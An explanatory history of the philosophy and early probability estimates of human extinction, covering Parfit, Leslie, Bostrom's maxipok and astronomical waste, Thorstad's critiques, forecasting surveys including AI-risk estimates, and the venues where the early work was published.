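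In a 1983 article on the climatic effects of nuclear war, Carl Sagan used a finite number of future lives instead of infinity. He assumed that humanity would last another ten million years, a typical span for a successful species, with a steady population of about five billion and lifetimes of about a century. That gives 500 trillion lives. He concluded that the stakes were a million times greater in a war that ended humanity than in one that killed "only" hundreds of millions.

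In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's people, and one that kills everyone. He expected most readers to see the greater difference between peace and the first war, but he thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater, because survivors could rebuild, the Earth will stay habitable for perhaps a billion years, and civilisation is only a few thousand years old. The ranking would be reversed if only deaths counted, since the step from peace to the first war kills 99 times as many people as the step from there to extinction.

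Parfit gave two possible reasons for this conclusion. Utilitarians would count the lost happiness of all the people who would never live. Others might care most about science, art and progress towards a just world, and the highest achievements in these areas probably lie in the future. Someone who denies that extra happy people make the world better can still accept the second reason.

### Leslie on people who might never exist

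Leslie worried about philosophers who accept neither reason. In his February 1996 article, he complained that many of them saw ethics as "just a way of reducing conflicts between people, if there are any people". An empty planet has no conflicts, so on this view there is no ethical objection to extinction. These philosophers also held that only actual people can have rights. By their reasoning, if the loss of the ozone layer killed everyone, nobody would have been deprived of a right to be born, because the next generation would never exist.

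Leslie called this bad philosophy but did not say in the article where it goes wrong. One can accept that a person who never exists has no rights and still think the world is worse without them. Leslie had a particular reason to think so, since he believed the universe exists because it is good that it should. On that view, the goodness of something merely possible can be a reason for it to exist, even before there are any people. Few philosophers share his explanation of the universe, so most people who agree with him about extinction need a different argument.

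### Maxipok and the last party

In his 2002 paper on existential risks, Bostrom turned this priority into a rule he called maxipok: "Maximize the probability of an okay outcome", where an okay outcome is any that avoids existential disaster. He presented it as at best a rule of thumb, because there are clearly other moral aims, but he thought it would help people resist "feel-good projects". Preventing a future disaster relieves nobody's present suffering, so it gives people little of the satisfaction they get from other charity, and he wanted society to give more credit to those who do it.

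He distinguished maxipok from maximin, the rule of choosing the act with the best worst case. Suppose a government can spend money on defences that cut the risk of extinction from 10 to 5 per cent, or on a year of festivals that leave the risk unchanged. Extinction is the worst case either way, because no policy can remove every danger, but with the festivals people would enjoy themselves more beforehand. A government following maximin would therefore choose the festivals, while one following maxipok would choose the defences because they make survival more likely.

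### Thirty trillion lives a second

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many people could live in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. He made one estimate for minds running on computers and a more cautious one for biological humans. The table multiplies out his figures, assuming each life lasts a century.

| | Computer minds | Biological humans |
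|---|---|---|
| Stars | 10^13 | 10^13 |
| People each star could support | 10^42 ops / 10^17 ops per brain = 10^25 | 10^10 |
| Lives lost per century of delay | 10^38 | 10^23 |
| Lives lost per second of delay | 3 × 10^28 | 3 × 10^13 |

Bostrom estimated that 10^29 possible computer minds are lost with each second of delay. That is about three times too high, though he said that only the huge size of the numbers mattered. Even the cautious estimate is thirty trillion possible lives lost per second. A utilitarian might therefore conclude that nothing matters more than advancing technology as fast as possible.

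Bostrom argued that this is the wrong conclusion because humanity might never settle space at all. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people today can speed up or delay settlement by only years or decades. Suppose the settled future would last a billion years and each of those years would be equally valuable:

- Delaying settlement by one year loses one year in a billion.
- Reducing the risk of existential disaster by one percentage point gains, on average, 1 per cent of a billion years, which is ten million years.

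A delay is therefore worthwhile if it lasts less than ten million years for each percentage point of risk it removes. The limit is actually somewhat higher, because a delay loses nothing if humanity dies out anyway. Bostrom concluded that utilitarians should make reducing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four".

The number of stars makes no difference to this comparison, since it multiplies the loss from delay and the benefit of safety equally. The enormous populations matter only when someone compares preventing extinction with a different cause, such as fighting malaria. People have also misunderstood the title. EA Forum's *Astronomical waste* notes that later writers often use the phrase for the loss if humanity never spreads, whereas Bostrom meant the loss from spreading late.

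Bostrom allowed that the waste would still be enormous if future benefits were discounted somewhat. But discounting drastically changes the choice between speed and safety. If a benefit loses 1 per cent of its value for every year it is postponed, and humanity has an even chance of settling space, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point justifies a delay of only two years. Most utilitarians reject such discounting because they see no reason why happiness should count for less merely because it comes later.

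### Do additional people make the world better?

The strict priority for safety depends on counting every extra happy life as a gain. Parfit gave a strong reason to think that ethics cannot be only about harm to particular people. Suppose a country uses up its resources, making life much poorer two centuries later. The policy also changes who meets whom and when they have children, so none of the people alive then would have existed without it. If their lives are worth living, the policy has harmed none of them, yet it still seems wrong. Parfit called this the non-identity problem.

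It shows that we should care how well off future people are, whoever they turn out to be, but not that we should want more of them. Adding up everyone's welfare also has a consequence that Parfit found hard to accept. Ten billion people with a welfare of 100 each have a total of one trillion. Two trillion people with a welfare of 1 each, whose lives are barely worth living, have twice as much, so by this measure their world is better. Parfit named this the Repugnant Conclusion.

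Parfit looked for a "Theory X" that would avoid such results and solve the non-identity problem, but admitted that he had not found it. Philosophers still disagree about whether anyone can. Beard and Kaczmarek argue in *On Theory X and What Matters Most* that Parfit's life's work contains all the necessary parts, while others think no satisfactory theory is possible. A person can believe that extinction would be terrible without settling this question, but the claim that it would be 10^38 times as bad as one death requires something close to the total view.

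### If only existing people count

In the last part of *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom considered a "person-affecting" utilitarian, who cares about people who exist or will exist anyway but sees no loss when someone is never born. If nobody now alive will live to enjoy the settlement of space, extinction in 2003 would have taken an average of 40 years of life from each of six billion people. Reducing the risk by one percentage point would save the equivalent of 60 million lives. That would be a great achievement, but Bostrom saw extinction, on this view, as a problem of the same broad scale as poverty, hunger and disease. This utilitarian would therefore have to compare what her money could do about each.

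He then asked whether some people alive today might survive long enough to benefit, perhaps because nanotechnology halted ageing. Given how poor technological forecasts have been, he thought it overconfident to put the chance below about 1 per cent. If the benefits included billions of years of enhanced life, even a 1 per cent chance would be worth a great deal. But people who die before the technology arrives get nothing from it. In 2002 he had allowed that the 150,000 deaths each day might already be part of the disaster.

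Those deaths came to about 0.9 per cent of the world's population each year. On these assumptions, a year's delay would help existing people only if it cut the risk of extinction by about 0.9 percentage points. The total utilitarian in the earlier calculation would accept the same delay for a cut of one in a billion. Someone concerned only with existing people and a total utilitarian could therefore recommend opposite policies even if they agreed about every danger.

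Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, worked out the case for haste in detail. He assumed that people have an average of 40 years left, and that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that launching it kills everyone, launching now gives people longer lives on average than never launching as long as

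(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below 97 per cent. It does not mean that people should accept such a risk, because waiting may reduce it. In Bostrom's models, the best delay is usually a few years at most, unless the initial risk is very high and safety research is slow. If safety research is very slow, an early launch can be better, because people would die during the delay while safety improved little. He often favours developing the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment.

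The basic timing model probably overstates the harm of waiting. It gives everyone the same chance of dying each year, so an average of 40 remaining years implies that 2.5 per cent die annually. But the 170,000 daily deaths he cites are only about 0.75 per cent of the world's population a year. Over a delay of a few years, the model therefore predicts about three times as many deaths as would really occur.

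In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom has not withdrawn his 2003 conclusion, and the new paper cites it as showing that very long delays could be best from an impersonal point of view. In the paper's forum version, Bostrom explained that he had planned to analyse the impersonal view too but left it out for length, and that a judgement about the best timing overall would have to include other factors. The omission matters because nearly everyone who gives extinction special priority does so partly for the sake of later generations.

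### How long would survival last?

Bostrom's figure of ten million years assumes that humanity, having escaped disaster once, goes on to enjoy a billion years. Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, asked what happens if danger returns every century. In his simplest model, each century has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is

v × (1 − r) / r

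At a risk of 20 per cent per century, this comes to only four centuries' worth of value. The benefit of making the present century safer is surprisingly small:

1. Suppose people cut this century's risk by a fraction f. The chance of surviving it rises by f × r.
2. If humanity survives the century, that century and all later ones are worth v / r in expectation.
3. The gain is f × r × v / r = f × v.

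Removing all the risk in this century is therefore worth one extra century, whether the risk is 20 per cent or 2 per cent. The size of the risk makes no difference because a more dangerous world also has a shorter expected future to protect. At 20 per cent, reducing the risk by one percentage point is worth about five more years of human life, far less than ten million.

Later centuries may be better than ours, with more people living longer and happier lives. Thorstad therefore tried letting the value of each century grow in proportion to its number, counting from ours, or to the square of that number. The table gives the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, as a multiple of the value of the present century.

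| Risk per century | No growth | Steady growth | Growth with the square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| 2% | 0.1 | 5 | 495 |
| 0.2% | 0.1 | 50 | 49,950 |
| 0.02% | 0.1 | 500 | about 5 million |

The populations Bostrom describes would eventually be far larger than these growth rates allow, but they could not grow that large quickly. Even at the speed of light, settlers would need tens of millions of years to reach much of the supercluster. If the risk of extinction is 20 per cent per century, the chance of surviving just the first 10,000 years is about one in five billion.

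Someone who thinks the present is very dangerous can still value safety enormously if they assume the danger will soon pass. Thorstad calls this assumption the time of perils hypothesis and traces it to Sagan. If the risk is 20 per cent this century but 0.01 per cent in every later one, removing a tenth of the present risk is worth about 200 centuries. Thorstad thinks the hypothesis is poorly supported. Spreading through space would protect humanity against asteroids and most diseases, but less against a hostile superintelligence that could follow the colonists, and not at all against Leslie's expanding bubble.

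Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, applied the same reasoning to a published estimate of the value of preventing biological catastrophes. The original study assumed that spending $250 billion would cut the risk by 1 per cent of its level, and its most favourable model put the cost at between 13 cents and $5 per future year of life saved. Thorstad added a 20 per cent total risk of extinction per century and assumed that the money would reduce only this century's biological risk. These changes raised the cost to between $250 and $1,000 per year of life, compared with about $100 for good global health programmes. With a total risk of 1 per cent per century, the cost was $13 to $50, which is still cheaper than those programmes.

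*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thought it overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low chance of lasting a billion years. Such uncertainty can greatly raise the value of reducing risk now. Suppose someone is 99 per cent sure that the risk will stay at 20 per cent per century, but sees a 1 per cent chance that it will fall to one in a million after this century. Removing a tenth of the present risk is then worth about 200 expected centuries of survival, nearly all of them from the future she thinks unlikely. Thorstad's models therefore do not refute the priority of preventing extinction, but they show that it depends on beliefs about risk in the distant future, for which nobody has much evidence.

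### Small chances of enormous benefits

Bostrom's figures make it too easy to justify almost anything. If 10^38 people could live in each century for a billion years, the future could contain 10^45 lives. A scheme with one chance in 10^30 of securing that future would be worth 10^15 lives on average, thousands of times as many people as have ever been born. It would outweigh a guaranteed cure for malaria. Philosophers call a theory "fanatical" if it lets tiny probabilities of vast benefits outweigh any certain good.

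Bostrom thought that existential disaster was far from improbable. But a particular donation or research paper may still do little to reduce the danger. He wrote that even the slightest effect on the chance of settling space outweighs any effect on when it happens. This applies to accidental effects too. Building a school might make extinction slightly more or less likely, and if nobody can tell which, a rule that puts this effect first is no help in deciding whether to build the school.

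One way to avoid fanaticism is to put an upper limit on how good a future can be. *Beyond Existential Risk* (MacAskill and Assadi 2026) describes a society of a hundred billion people who are free, peaceful and wonderfully happy. Few of us would swap a guarantee of that society for a 0.1 per cent chance of something even better and a 99.9 per cent chance of extinction. With a limit on value, extinction is still a terrible loss, but the difference between 10^23 and 10^38 people may hardly matter. Parfit had objected that limiting the value of happy lives leads to absurd results unless the badness of suffering is limited too. A large enough civilisation would be bad overall, even if nearly everyone in it was happy, because the suffering of a tiny minority would keep adding up.

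### From very important to overriding

Maxipok ignores differences between futures that avoid disaster. MacAskill and Assadi show why this can be a mistake with the example of a strong world government that would reduce the risk of extinction from 1 per cent to zero but make the whole future 5 per cent worse. If a good future has a value of 100, the expected values are:

- without the government, 0.99 × 100 = 99;
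- with it, 1 × 95 = 95.

Under Maxipok, the government is the right choice, even though the expected result is worse. A 5 per cent loss would not count as an existential disaster because it does not drastically curtail humanity's potential. MacAskill and Assadi therefore want people who care about the distant future to also work on institutions and values that might become permanent in the coming century.

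The rule works well if nearly all futures are either very good or very bad, and Bostrom later offered a possible defence of it, suggesting that any sufficiently good civilisation might gradually approach the best one. MacAskill and Assadi doubt this, because a dictator with a permanently stable regime could discover what is good and not care, or avoid finding out for fear of changing his mind. A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a forum post about the same argument, replied that the rule may be useful even if its strong form is false. This is a fair defence of the 2002 version, which Bostrom had called a rule of thumb, but accepting it means giving up the claim that safety always comes first.

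The philosopher Émile Torres, who had earlier supported research on existential risk, attacked the priority given to preventing extinction in essays published in 2021. Torres argued that it treats people as containers for value, makes poverty and the ordinary harms of climate change seem trivial, and could be used to excuse atrocities committed for the sake of trillions of future lives. Unlike Thorstad, who disputes the size of the benefit, Torres would object even if the estimates were right.

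Most moral views forbid some ways of bringing about good results, and many give people special duties to their families or to those they have wronged. On these views, preventing extinction could be the most valuable thing a charity can do and still not be a reason to kill or to neglect one's children. Bostrom allowed for this in 2003, writing that views which combine utilitarian and other principles might or might not support his conclusion. But a year earlier he had argued that the need to prevent extinction could override the usual prohibition on attacking another country, so Torres had reason to worry about what else it might override.

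## The first probability estimates of human extinction, 1993 to 2003

The value of preventing extinction depends partly on how likely extinction is. Between 1993 and 2003, four authors published numerical estimates of humanity's prospects: Gott, Leslie, Bostrom and the astronomer Martin Rees, whose popular book *Our Final Century* came out in 2003. Their estimates look very different, partly because they were answering different questions.

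| Author | Event | Period | Method | Figure or wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gott, 1993 | End of the species | Open | Its age so far | 5,100 to 7.8 million more years, with 95 per cent confidence |
| Leslie, article of February 1996 | Extinction | 500 years | Judgement of the known dangers | "only about 5 per cent" |
| Leslie, same article | Extinction | 500 years | The same, plus the doomsday argument | "I found myself changing this to 40 per cent" |
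| Leslie, book of March 1996 | Avoiding extinction | 500 years | Judgement | "perhaps as high as 70 per cent" |
| Bostrom, 2002 | Existential disaster | None given | Judgement | "lower than 25% would be misguided" |
| Rees, 2003 | Survival of civilisation | To 2100 | Judgement | "no better than fifty-fifty" |

### What each number refers to

Rees was writing about "our present civilization", according to the sentence quoted in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments* (Rowe and Beard, 2018). A collapse that left a few million farmers alive would end that civilisation but not the species, so someone could accept his even odds and still think extinction very unlikely. Asked in Vision's *Our Fragile Future* whether he was predicting the end of the world, Rees said no. But the book's British subtitle was *The 50/50 Threat to Humanity's Survival*. Tickell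 (2003), in *A darker future for our pale blue dot*, thought the publishers wanted to frighten readers. Some scholars later repeated the subtitle's mistake. *Apocalypse Now?* (2016), for example, cites Rees for a 50 per cent probability of human extinction by 2100.

Estimates can differ a thousandfold depending on which event they cover. Rowe and Beard summarise a 2015 report that gave a 5 per cent chance of a nuclear war within a century that could start a decline towards permanent collapse or extinction, and a 0.005 per cent chance of one that actually led to either.

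Bostrom's estimate covers more than extinction, since it includes outcomes such as a permanent world tyranny, and he gave no period for it. Spread evenly over five centuries, a 25 per cent risk is 5.6 per cent per century, and over a hundred centuries it is 0.3 per cent. Seven years later, when he summarised the field in *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom wrote that he had meant existential disaster "in this century", which is a far stronger claim than his original wording made.

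He also reported Leslie's figure as a 30 per cent risk. In the book, Leslie put the chance of avoiding extinction at "perhaps as high as 70 per cent", so 30 per cent is the lowest risk he was suggesting. This is compatible with the 40 per cent he had given in a newspaper a month earlier. Bostrom's 25 per cent and Rees's even odds are also lower limits, since both men allowed that the danger might be greater.

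### Leslie's figures per century

Leslie's five centuries can be converted into one by assuming a constant hazard, meaning that each century carries the same risk. If R is the risk over 500 years, the risk per century is

1 − (1 − R)^(1/5)

| Estimate | Over 500 years | Per century |
|---|---|---|
| Gott's rule, counting years | 0.25% | 0.05% |
| Leslie, before the doomsday argument | 5% | 1.0% |
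| Leslie, book | 30% | 6.9% |
| Leslie, after the doomsday argument | 40% | 9.7% |

Counting births instead of years would raise Gott's figure to 56 per cent over 500 years. *Apocalypse Now?* also counts births and forecasts a risk of about 0.2 per cent a year for this century, or 18 per cent in total.

Leslie expected some dangers soon and thought runaway nanotechnology was probably two or three centuries away, rather than assuming a constant hazard. If all the danger came in the first century, his 40 per cent would apply to that century alone. The conversion helps compare his figures with forecasts for 2100, but it does not give his own estimate for this century.

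### From 5 to 40 per cent

Bayes's rule shows how far Leslie let the doomsday argument move him:

1. A risk of 5 per cent means odds of 5 to 95, or 1 to 19.
2. A risk of 40 per cent means odds of 40 to 60, or 2 to 3.
3. The likelihood ratio is therefore 2/3 divided by 1/19, which is about 12.7.

The population figures in the same article imply a much larger shift. Leslie wrote that about one in ten of all humans so far are alive today. The share of all humans who will have lived when we do may be perhaps only one in 10,000 if humanity lasts much longer, or fewer than one in ten million if it colonises the galaxy. Dividing one in ten by these fractions gives likelihood ratios of 1,000 and a million. Even the smaller ratio would have raised his 5 per cent estimate to 98 per cent.

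He did not explain in the article why he stopped at 40. One possible reason is his view that the argument is weaker if the future is not yet settled. Someone who thought there was a 38 per cent chance that the argument applied in full, and otherwise kept to 5 per cent, would arrive at 40. He may also have thought that humanity could survive the five centuries but die out soon afterwards, which would still make our place in history fairly ordinary. If Doom Soon means a total of 100 billion people, a ratio of 12.7 implies a total of about 1.3 trillion, which would take some 8,000 more years to reach at 150 million births a year. Leslie gave neither calculation, and his phrase "found myself changing this" sounds more like a judgement than a calculated result.

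The starting figure matters just as much. If he had started at 0.1 per cent, the same ratio would have taken him only to 1.3 per cent. He supported the 5 per cent with a list of dangers but gave no probability for any of them. For example, he wrote that numerous climatologists saw a large chance of runaway greenhouse warming unless countries cut their emissions, because warming would release methane, which would cause more warming. He said this could be fatal. If he agreed with those climatologists, 5 per cent for all the dangers together looks too low, and if he did not, he needed to tell readers how heavily he had discounted their view.

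### Bracewell's objection

Bracewell criticised Leslie's method in Times Higher Education. When people face several risks of death, actuaries calculate the combined chance of dying in each year, and from that the average time a person has left. Leslie chose not to combine his dangers in this way because, he said, the total "cannot possibly exceed 100 per cent". Bracewell complained that after so much technical discussion Leslie told readers only what he felt "inclined to say".

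Leslie's reason is a good objection to adding probabilities, but an actuary would multiply the chances of survival instead. If each of his 23 dangers had a 5 per cent chance of ending humanity within five centuries, adding them would give an impossible 115 per cent. Multiplying 23 survival chances of 0.95 gives 0.31, so the combined risk is 69 per cent, and no number of extra dangers could push it above 100 per cent.

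Leslie could have given a better reason, which is that this multiplication treats the dangers as independent. If one cause would set off all 23 or none, the total risk would be only 5 per cent. Actuaries can study how causes of death are related because they have records of millions of deaths, but nobody has such records of extinctions among species like ours.

The calculation would still have been worth doing in reverse. For 23 independent dangers to produce a total risk of 5 per cent, they must average about 0.22 per cent each, or 1 in 450. Bracewell noted that Leslie found high risks in case after case, which is hard to reconcile with so low an average. Leslie would have had to raise his total, play down some of the dangers or explain how they overlapped.

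### Bostrom's direct and indirect methods

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom described two ways to estimate humanity's chances. In the direct method, a forecaster lists the possible disasters, gives each a probability and subtracts the sum from one. Leslie had worried about this addition. The method works only if each probability is the chance that the disaster happens before any of the others. The forecaster also has to answer hard questions, such as how long governments could keep nanotechnology under strict control. Bostrom ranked the disasters roughly but did not publish a probability for any of them.

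The indirect method starts from general facts about our situation and so requires fewer guesses about future technology. Bostrom discussed the lack of any sign of alien civilisations, the doomsday argument and the simulation argument. He also warned that our ancestors' survival is weak evidence that we are safe, because even if most planets with life suffer a sterilising disaster, anyone wondering about the risk will be on one that escaped.

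Finally, he suggested that people may judge how likely a future is by how familiar it seems from films. Few films show humanity dying out suddenly without a fight, because that would be dull to watch. He called this the "good-story bias" and thought it might lead people to underestimate undramatic disasters. He also cited surveys in which people overrated themselves, including one in which 94 per cent of sociologists thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague. But he found the evidence on how people estimate risks ambiguous.

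It is hard to see how Bostrom reached 25 per cent from these arguments. He rejected the doomsday argument and thought we could learn little from the lack of signs of extraterrestrial life, and the simulation argument leaves open whether we die out. Most of his figure must therefore come from the direct method, for which he gave no numbers, saying he did not have room for the details. A critic who preferred 5 per cent could not have found the step where they disagreed. But his case for studying the subject did not depend on the figure, since he added that even a risk of about 1 per cent would deserve serious attention.

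### Surveys and tournaments

Bostrom later suspected that publication bias might explain the alarming early estimates, because people who think the threats are severe are more likely to write books about them. A survey he and Sandberg ran in 2008 may have had a similar bias, since they polled participants at an Oxford conference on global catastrophes, who presumably worried about the subject more than most. They advised readers to take the results "with a grain of salt", but others have often quoted its estimate of 19 per cent. That estimate appears in a 2018 forum discussion, *Current Estimates for Likelihood of X-Risk?*, along with a figure from the economist Nicholas Stern's review of climate change.

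Stern assumed a 0.1 per cent risk of extinction each year, which compounds to almost exactly Leslie's 40 per cent over 500 years. The agreement means little, because Stern needed a reason to give future benefits slightly less weight, and Simon Beard suggested in the discussion that he chose the highest figure that would not seem alarmist. Rowe and Beard add that Rees's statements seem to have strongly influenced Stern, so treating the two as independent experts partly counts Rees twice. Another participant pointed out that if Stern's rate never changed, civilisation would have less than one chance in 20,000 of lasting another 10,000 years.

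The Forecasting Research Institute held a more careful exercise in 2022 that rewarded accuracy and persuasive arguments. According to its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the 169 participants included experts on particular dangers and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The organisers hoped that debate would bring the two groups' views closer, but *The Extinction Tournament* reports that it did not. The table includes the tournament's results for AI, as summarised by Longterm Wiki, and recent figures from a revised version of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025).

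| Year | Who answered | Event | Estimate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Conference participants | Extinction by 2100 | 19% | *Current Estimates for Likelihood of X-Risk?* |
| 2014 | 170 experts | Existential catastrophe, given human-level AI | 18% (mean) | Rowe and Beard |
| 2017 | 352 machine-learning researchers | Extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, given human-level AI | 5% (median) | Rowe and Beard |
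| 2020 | Toby Ord | Existential catastrophe within a century | One in six | *The Economics of p(doom)* |
| 2022 | Tournament experts | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% (median) | Longterm Wiki |
| 2022 | Superforecasters | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% (median) | Longterm Wiki |
| 2026 | Users of the forecasting site Metaculus | Extinction or near-extinction by 2100 | 5% (mean) | *The Economics of p(doom)* |

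The confusion over Rees's figure has a recent parallel in *The Economics of p(doom)*, which describes Ord's one in six as a probability of extinction, although he was estimating existential catastrophe. The paper attributes about three of the five percentage points in the Metaculus estimate to AI. Individual guesses about AI vary even more, from 0 per cent (the AI researcher Yann LeCun) to about 50 per cent (Geoffrey Hinton) to almost 100 per cent (Yudkowsky).

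The estimates have not converged since 2003. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) calculates that the tournament experts' forecasts imply an annual extinction risk during a coming dangerous period 143 times as high as the superforecasters' forecasts do. By comparison, Leslie's final estimate of the risk per century was about ten times his first.

### What the numbers can be checked against

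One way to check forecasters is to look at their record on questions that are settled sooner. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's short-term questions had been settled, and the two groups had done about equally well overall. Both had underestimated progress in AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the experts had assigned probabilities of 21, 25 and 44 per cent to the scores that language models went on to achieve in three tests, and the superforecasters had assigned 9, 7 and 20 per cent. This is some reason to doubt the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 per cent, but people can misjudge how fast AI will improve and still be right about whether it will kill everyone.

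Humanity's survival so far is very weak evidence about these estimates. At a constant hazard, humanity had a 99.7 per cent chance of surviving the thirty years from 1996 to 2026 if Leslie's 5 per cent was right, and a 97 per cent chance if his 40 per cent was right, so its survival hardly favours one figure over the other. On the same assumption, civilisation had about an 85 per cent chance of lasting from 2003 to 2026 if Rees was right. Even in 2100, a single outcome cannot show whether his even odds were correct.

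Critics can examine an estimate more closely if its author breaks it into parts. Rowe and Beard describe how Martin Hellman did this for nuclear war in 2008:

1. In fifty years, three events could have led to a crisis like the Cuban one, and one did. That makes one such crisis per fifty years, or 2 per cent a year.
2. The chance that such a crisis leads someone to use a nuclear weapon is between 10 and 50 per cent.
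3. The chance that this leads to full-scale war is also between 10 and 50 per cent.

Multiplying these gives between 0.02 and 0.5 per cent a year, or roughly 2 to 39 per cent over a century. The range is very wide, but historians can debate the estimate for crises, and military experts can debate the estimates for the other two steps. Estimating the risk of extinction would require multiplying this result by the chance that such a war would kill everyone.

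Rowe and Beard would generally rank estimates drawn from past frequencies highest and one person's intuitive guess lowest. The estimates by Leslie, Bostrom and Rees fall near the bottom of that ranking. Rowe and Beard also recommend that forecasters say how confident they are in a probability, as climate scientists do, since an estimate for asteroids rests on far more evidence than one for AI.

Betting markets are not much help either. Bostrom noted that only a fool would bet on human extinction, because nobody could collect the winnings. Someone who expects extinction could borrow money now and promise to repay it with extra interest if humanity survives. But even Leslie's estimate of 40 per cent amounts to a risk of only 0.1 per cent a year, which would justify about 0.1 percentage points of extra interest, too little to distinguish from the effects of inflation and ordinary default.

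## Where this work was published and why universities neglected it

Apart from Gott's paper in *Nature*, the early estimates of humanity's chances of survival appeared in a newspaper, two books and a small electronic journal. Leslie and Bostrom published their papers on probability in established philosophy journals and their books with Routledge. Bostrom and Hanson published most of their work on machines in a transhumanist magazine, a new electronic journal and a small futures journal, or on their own websites.

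| Venue | Began | Who ran it | Who approved the texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mind* | 1876 | British philosophers | Academic referees |
| *Erkenntnis* | 1930 | Philosophers of science | Academic referees |
| *Synthese* | 1936 | Philosophers of science | Academic referees |
| *Extropy* | 1988 | Max More, later through his Extropy Institute | The editor, apparently without referees |
| *Journal of Transhumanism* | 1998 | World Transhumanist Association | Referees, sought partly on a mailing list |
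| Authors' websites | 1990s | The authors | Nobody |

Bostrom's 1998 paper on timelines appeared in the *International Journal of Futures Studies*. The journal's review process is now hard to trace, but that probably mattered little to readers. When Bostrom cited the paper in 2002, he gave the address of the copy on his own website, where he kept adding postscripts until 2008.

### A magazine and a journal

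*Extropy* printed Hanson's essay on uploads in 1994. More (1997), in *Extropy Institute information*, described it as a magazine about advanced technologies, with articles on life extension, smart drugs, machine intelligence, electronic money and how to abolish income tax, but did not mention refereeing. More (2001), in *Extropy magazine*, recalled that the print run reached about 4,000 copies, which is more readers than most philosophy papers get. He planned to move it to the web in 1997, and by 2001 a reader was complaining that no new article had appeared for over a year.

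Bostrom and the philosopher David Pearce founded the *Journal of Transhumanism* in early 1998 as a more scholarly alternative, and Hanson soon took over as chief editor. In *Seeking reviewers for J. of Transhumanism*, Hanson (1998) asked members of a mailing list who were willing to review submissions to send him a paragraph about their expertise. He hoped the journal would gain a reputation for academic quality. He reported that its slowest evaluation so far had taken three weeks; philosophy journals often take months.

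The Journal of Ethics and Emerging Technologies' *Journal History* gives an acceptance rate of roughly 20 per cent over the years. It also says that the journal became the *Journal of Evolution and Technology* in 2004. That date is too late, because Walker (2001), then editor-in-chief, announced the new name in the journal in July 2001.

The Journal of Evolution and Technology was tiny. Its contents page (2003) lists one article in each of the first twelve volumes, so *Existential Risks*, which Bostrom published in volume 9, was the journal's ninth article. People who edited the journal at some point wrote five of the twelve. This doesn't prove that the refereeing was lenient, but an editor who looks for referees in such a small circle will often find the author's friends.

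### From a talk to a journal article

Bostrom first presented his work on existential risks at the Foresight Institute's gathering in Palo Alto on 20–22 April 2001. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Bangs, Whimpers, Shrieks, and Crunches* (2015) gives the talk's subtitle as "How Things Could Go Horribly Wrong". On 12 May Bostrom sent a mailing list the address of what he called a presentable version, and told anyone going to a transhumanist conference in Berlin that he would present the paper again there. In *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, he also invited comments on the Foresight Institute's website. He wondered whether the text might become a white paper for the institute, so he may not yet have chosen a journal.

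Bostrom then revised the paper. The abstract he posted in May refers to the potential of "human civilization", which the printed version changes to "Earth-originating intelligent life", a phrase that could include machines. The printed abstract also adds a mention of nuclear war. In a footnote, Bostrom explains that he wrote his advice on defence budgets before the attacks of September 2001 and that American priorities had since moved in the direction he wanted, so he was still working on the paper that autumn or later.

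Bostrom thanks several anonymous referees and thirteen named readers, including Leslie and Olum, who both disagreed with him about the doomsday argument. In February 2002, before any journal had published Bostrom's paper, Brian Atkins of the Singularity Institute, an organisation founded to work on superintelligence, recommended it to a mailing list as one of the "more definitive works in this area".

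Bostrom's paper came out on 1 March 2002, a little over ten months after the talk. Oxford's repository lists it as peer reviewed. The copy-editing was light enough to leave "draughts" in the printed list of familiar hazards, where Bostrom's website has "droughts".

### Eight works on superintelligence

The paper has 104 references, and Bostrom cites eight of them in his entry on badly programmed superintelligence:

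- two books by Moravec and one by the inventor Ray Kurzweil;
- Vinge's essay, in the magazine *Whole Earth Review*;
- the debate on Vinge's ideas that Hanson edited, in *Extropy Online*;
- Moravec's paper on computer hardware, in the *Journal of Transhumanism*;
- Bostrom's own paper on timelines;
- a text on "Friendly AI" that Yudkowsky had put on a website.

None of these works appeared in a mainstream philosophy journal. Bostrom could cite his own papers in *Mind*, *Synthese* and *Erkenntnis* on the doomsday argument and related puzzles. He cited *Physical Review D* and *Nature* on the bubble that might destroy space itself, and the *Journal of Virology* on the lethal mousepox virus. Superintelligence was one of the dangers that worried him most, but it had the least academic literature.

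A reference list reflects one author's choices, and he omitted Good's 1965 paper, which had appeared in an academic series on computing. Philosophers had also argued for decades about whether machines can think, a question Turing addressed in *Mind* in 1950, but they had written very little about what would happen to people if machines became much better than them at thinking.

### A philosophy that makes predictions

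Bostrom wanted philosophers to take up such questions as part of their job. He put *Predictions from Philosophy?* on his website in April 1997 and revised it twice, and it reached print in 2000 in *Coloquia Manilana*, a journal published in the Philippines. In it, Bostrom proposed "a philosophy whose aim is prediction". He thought that problems involving many sciences at once, including threats to the survival of intelligent life, were being left to politicians and the popular press because no specialist could handle them. Some first-class thinkers should therefore become polymaths, who would learn enough of each science to see how it bears on humanity's future. He gave three reasons why philosophers were suited to this:

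1. They are free to study whatever interests them, and many sciences began as branches of philosophy.
2. Their training teaches them to analyse arguments and clarify concepts.
3. Some philosophical problems, such as the doomsday argument, have consequences for what we should expect to happen.

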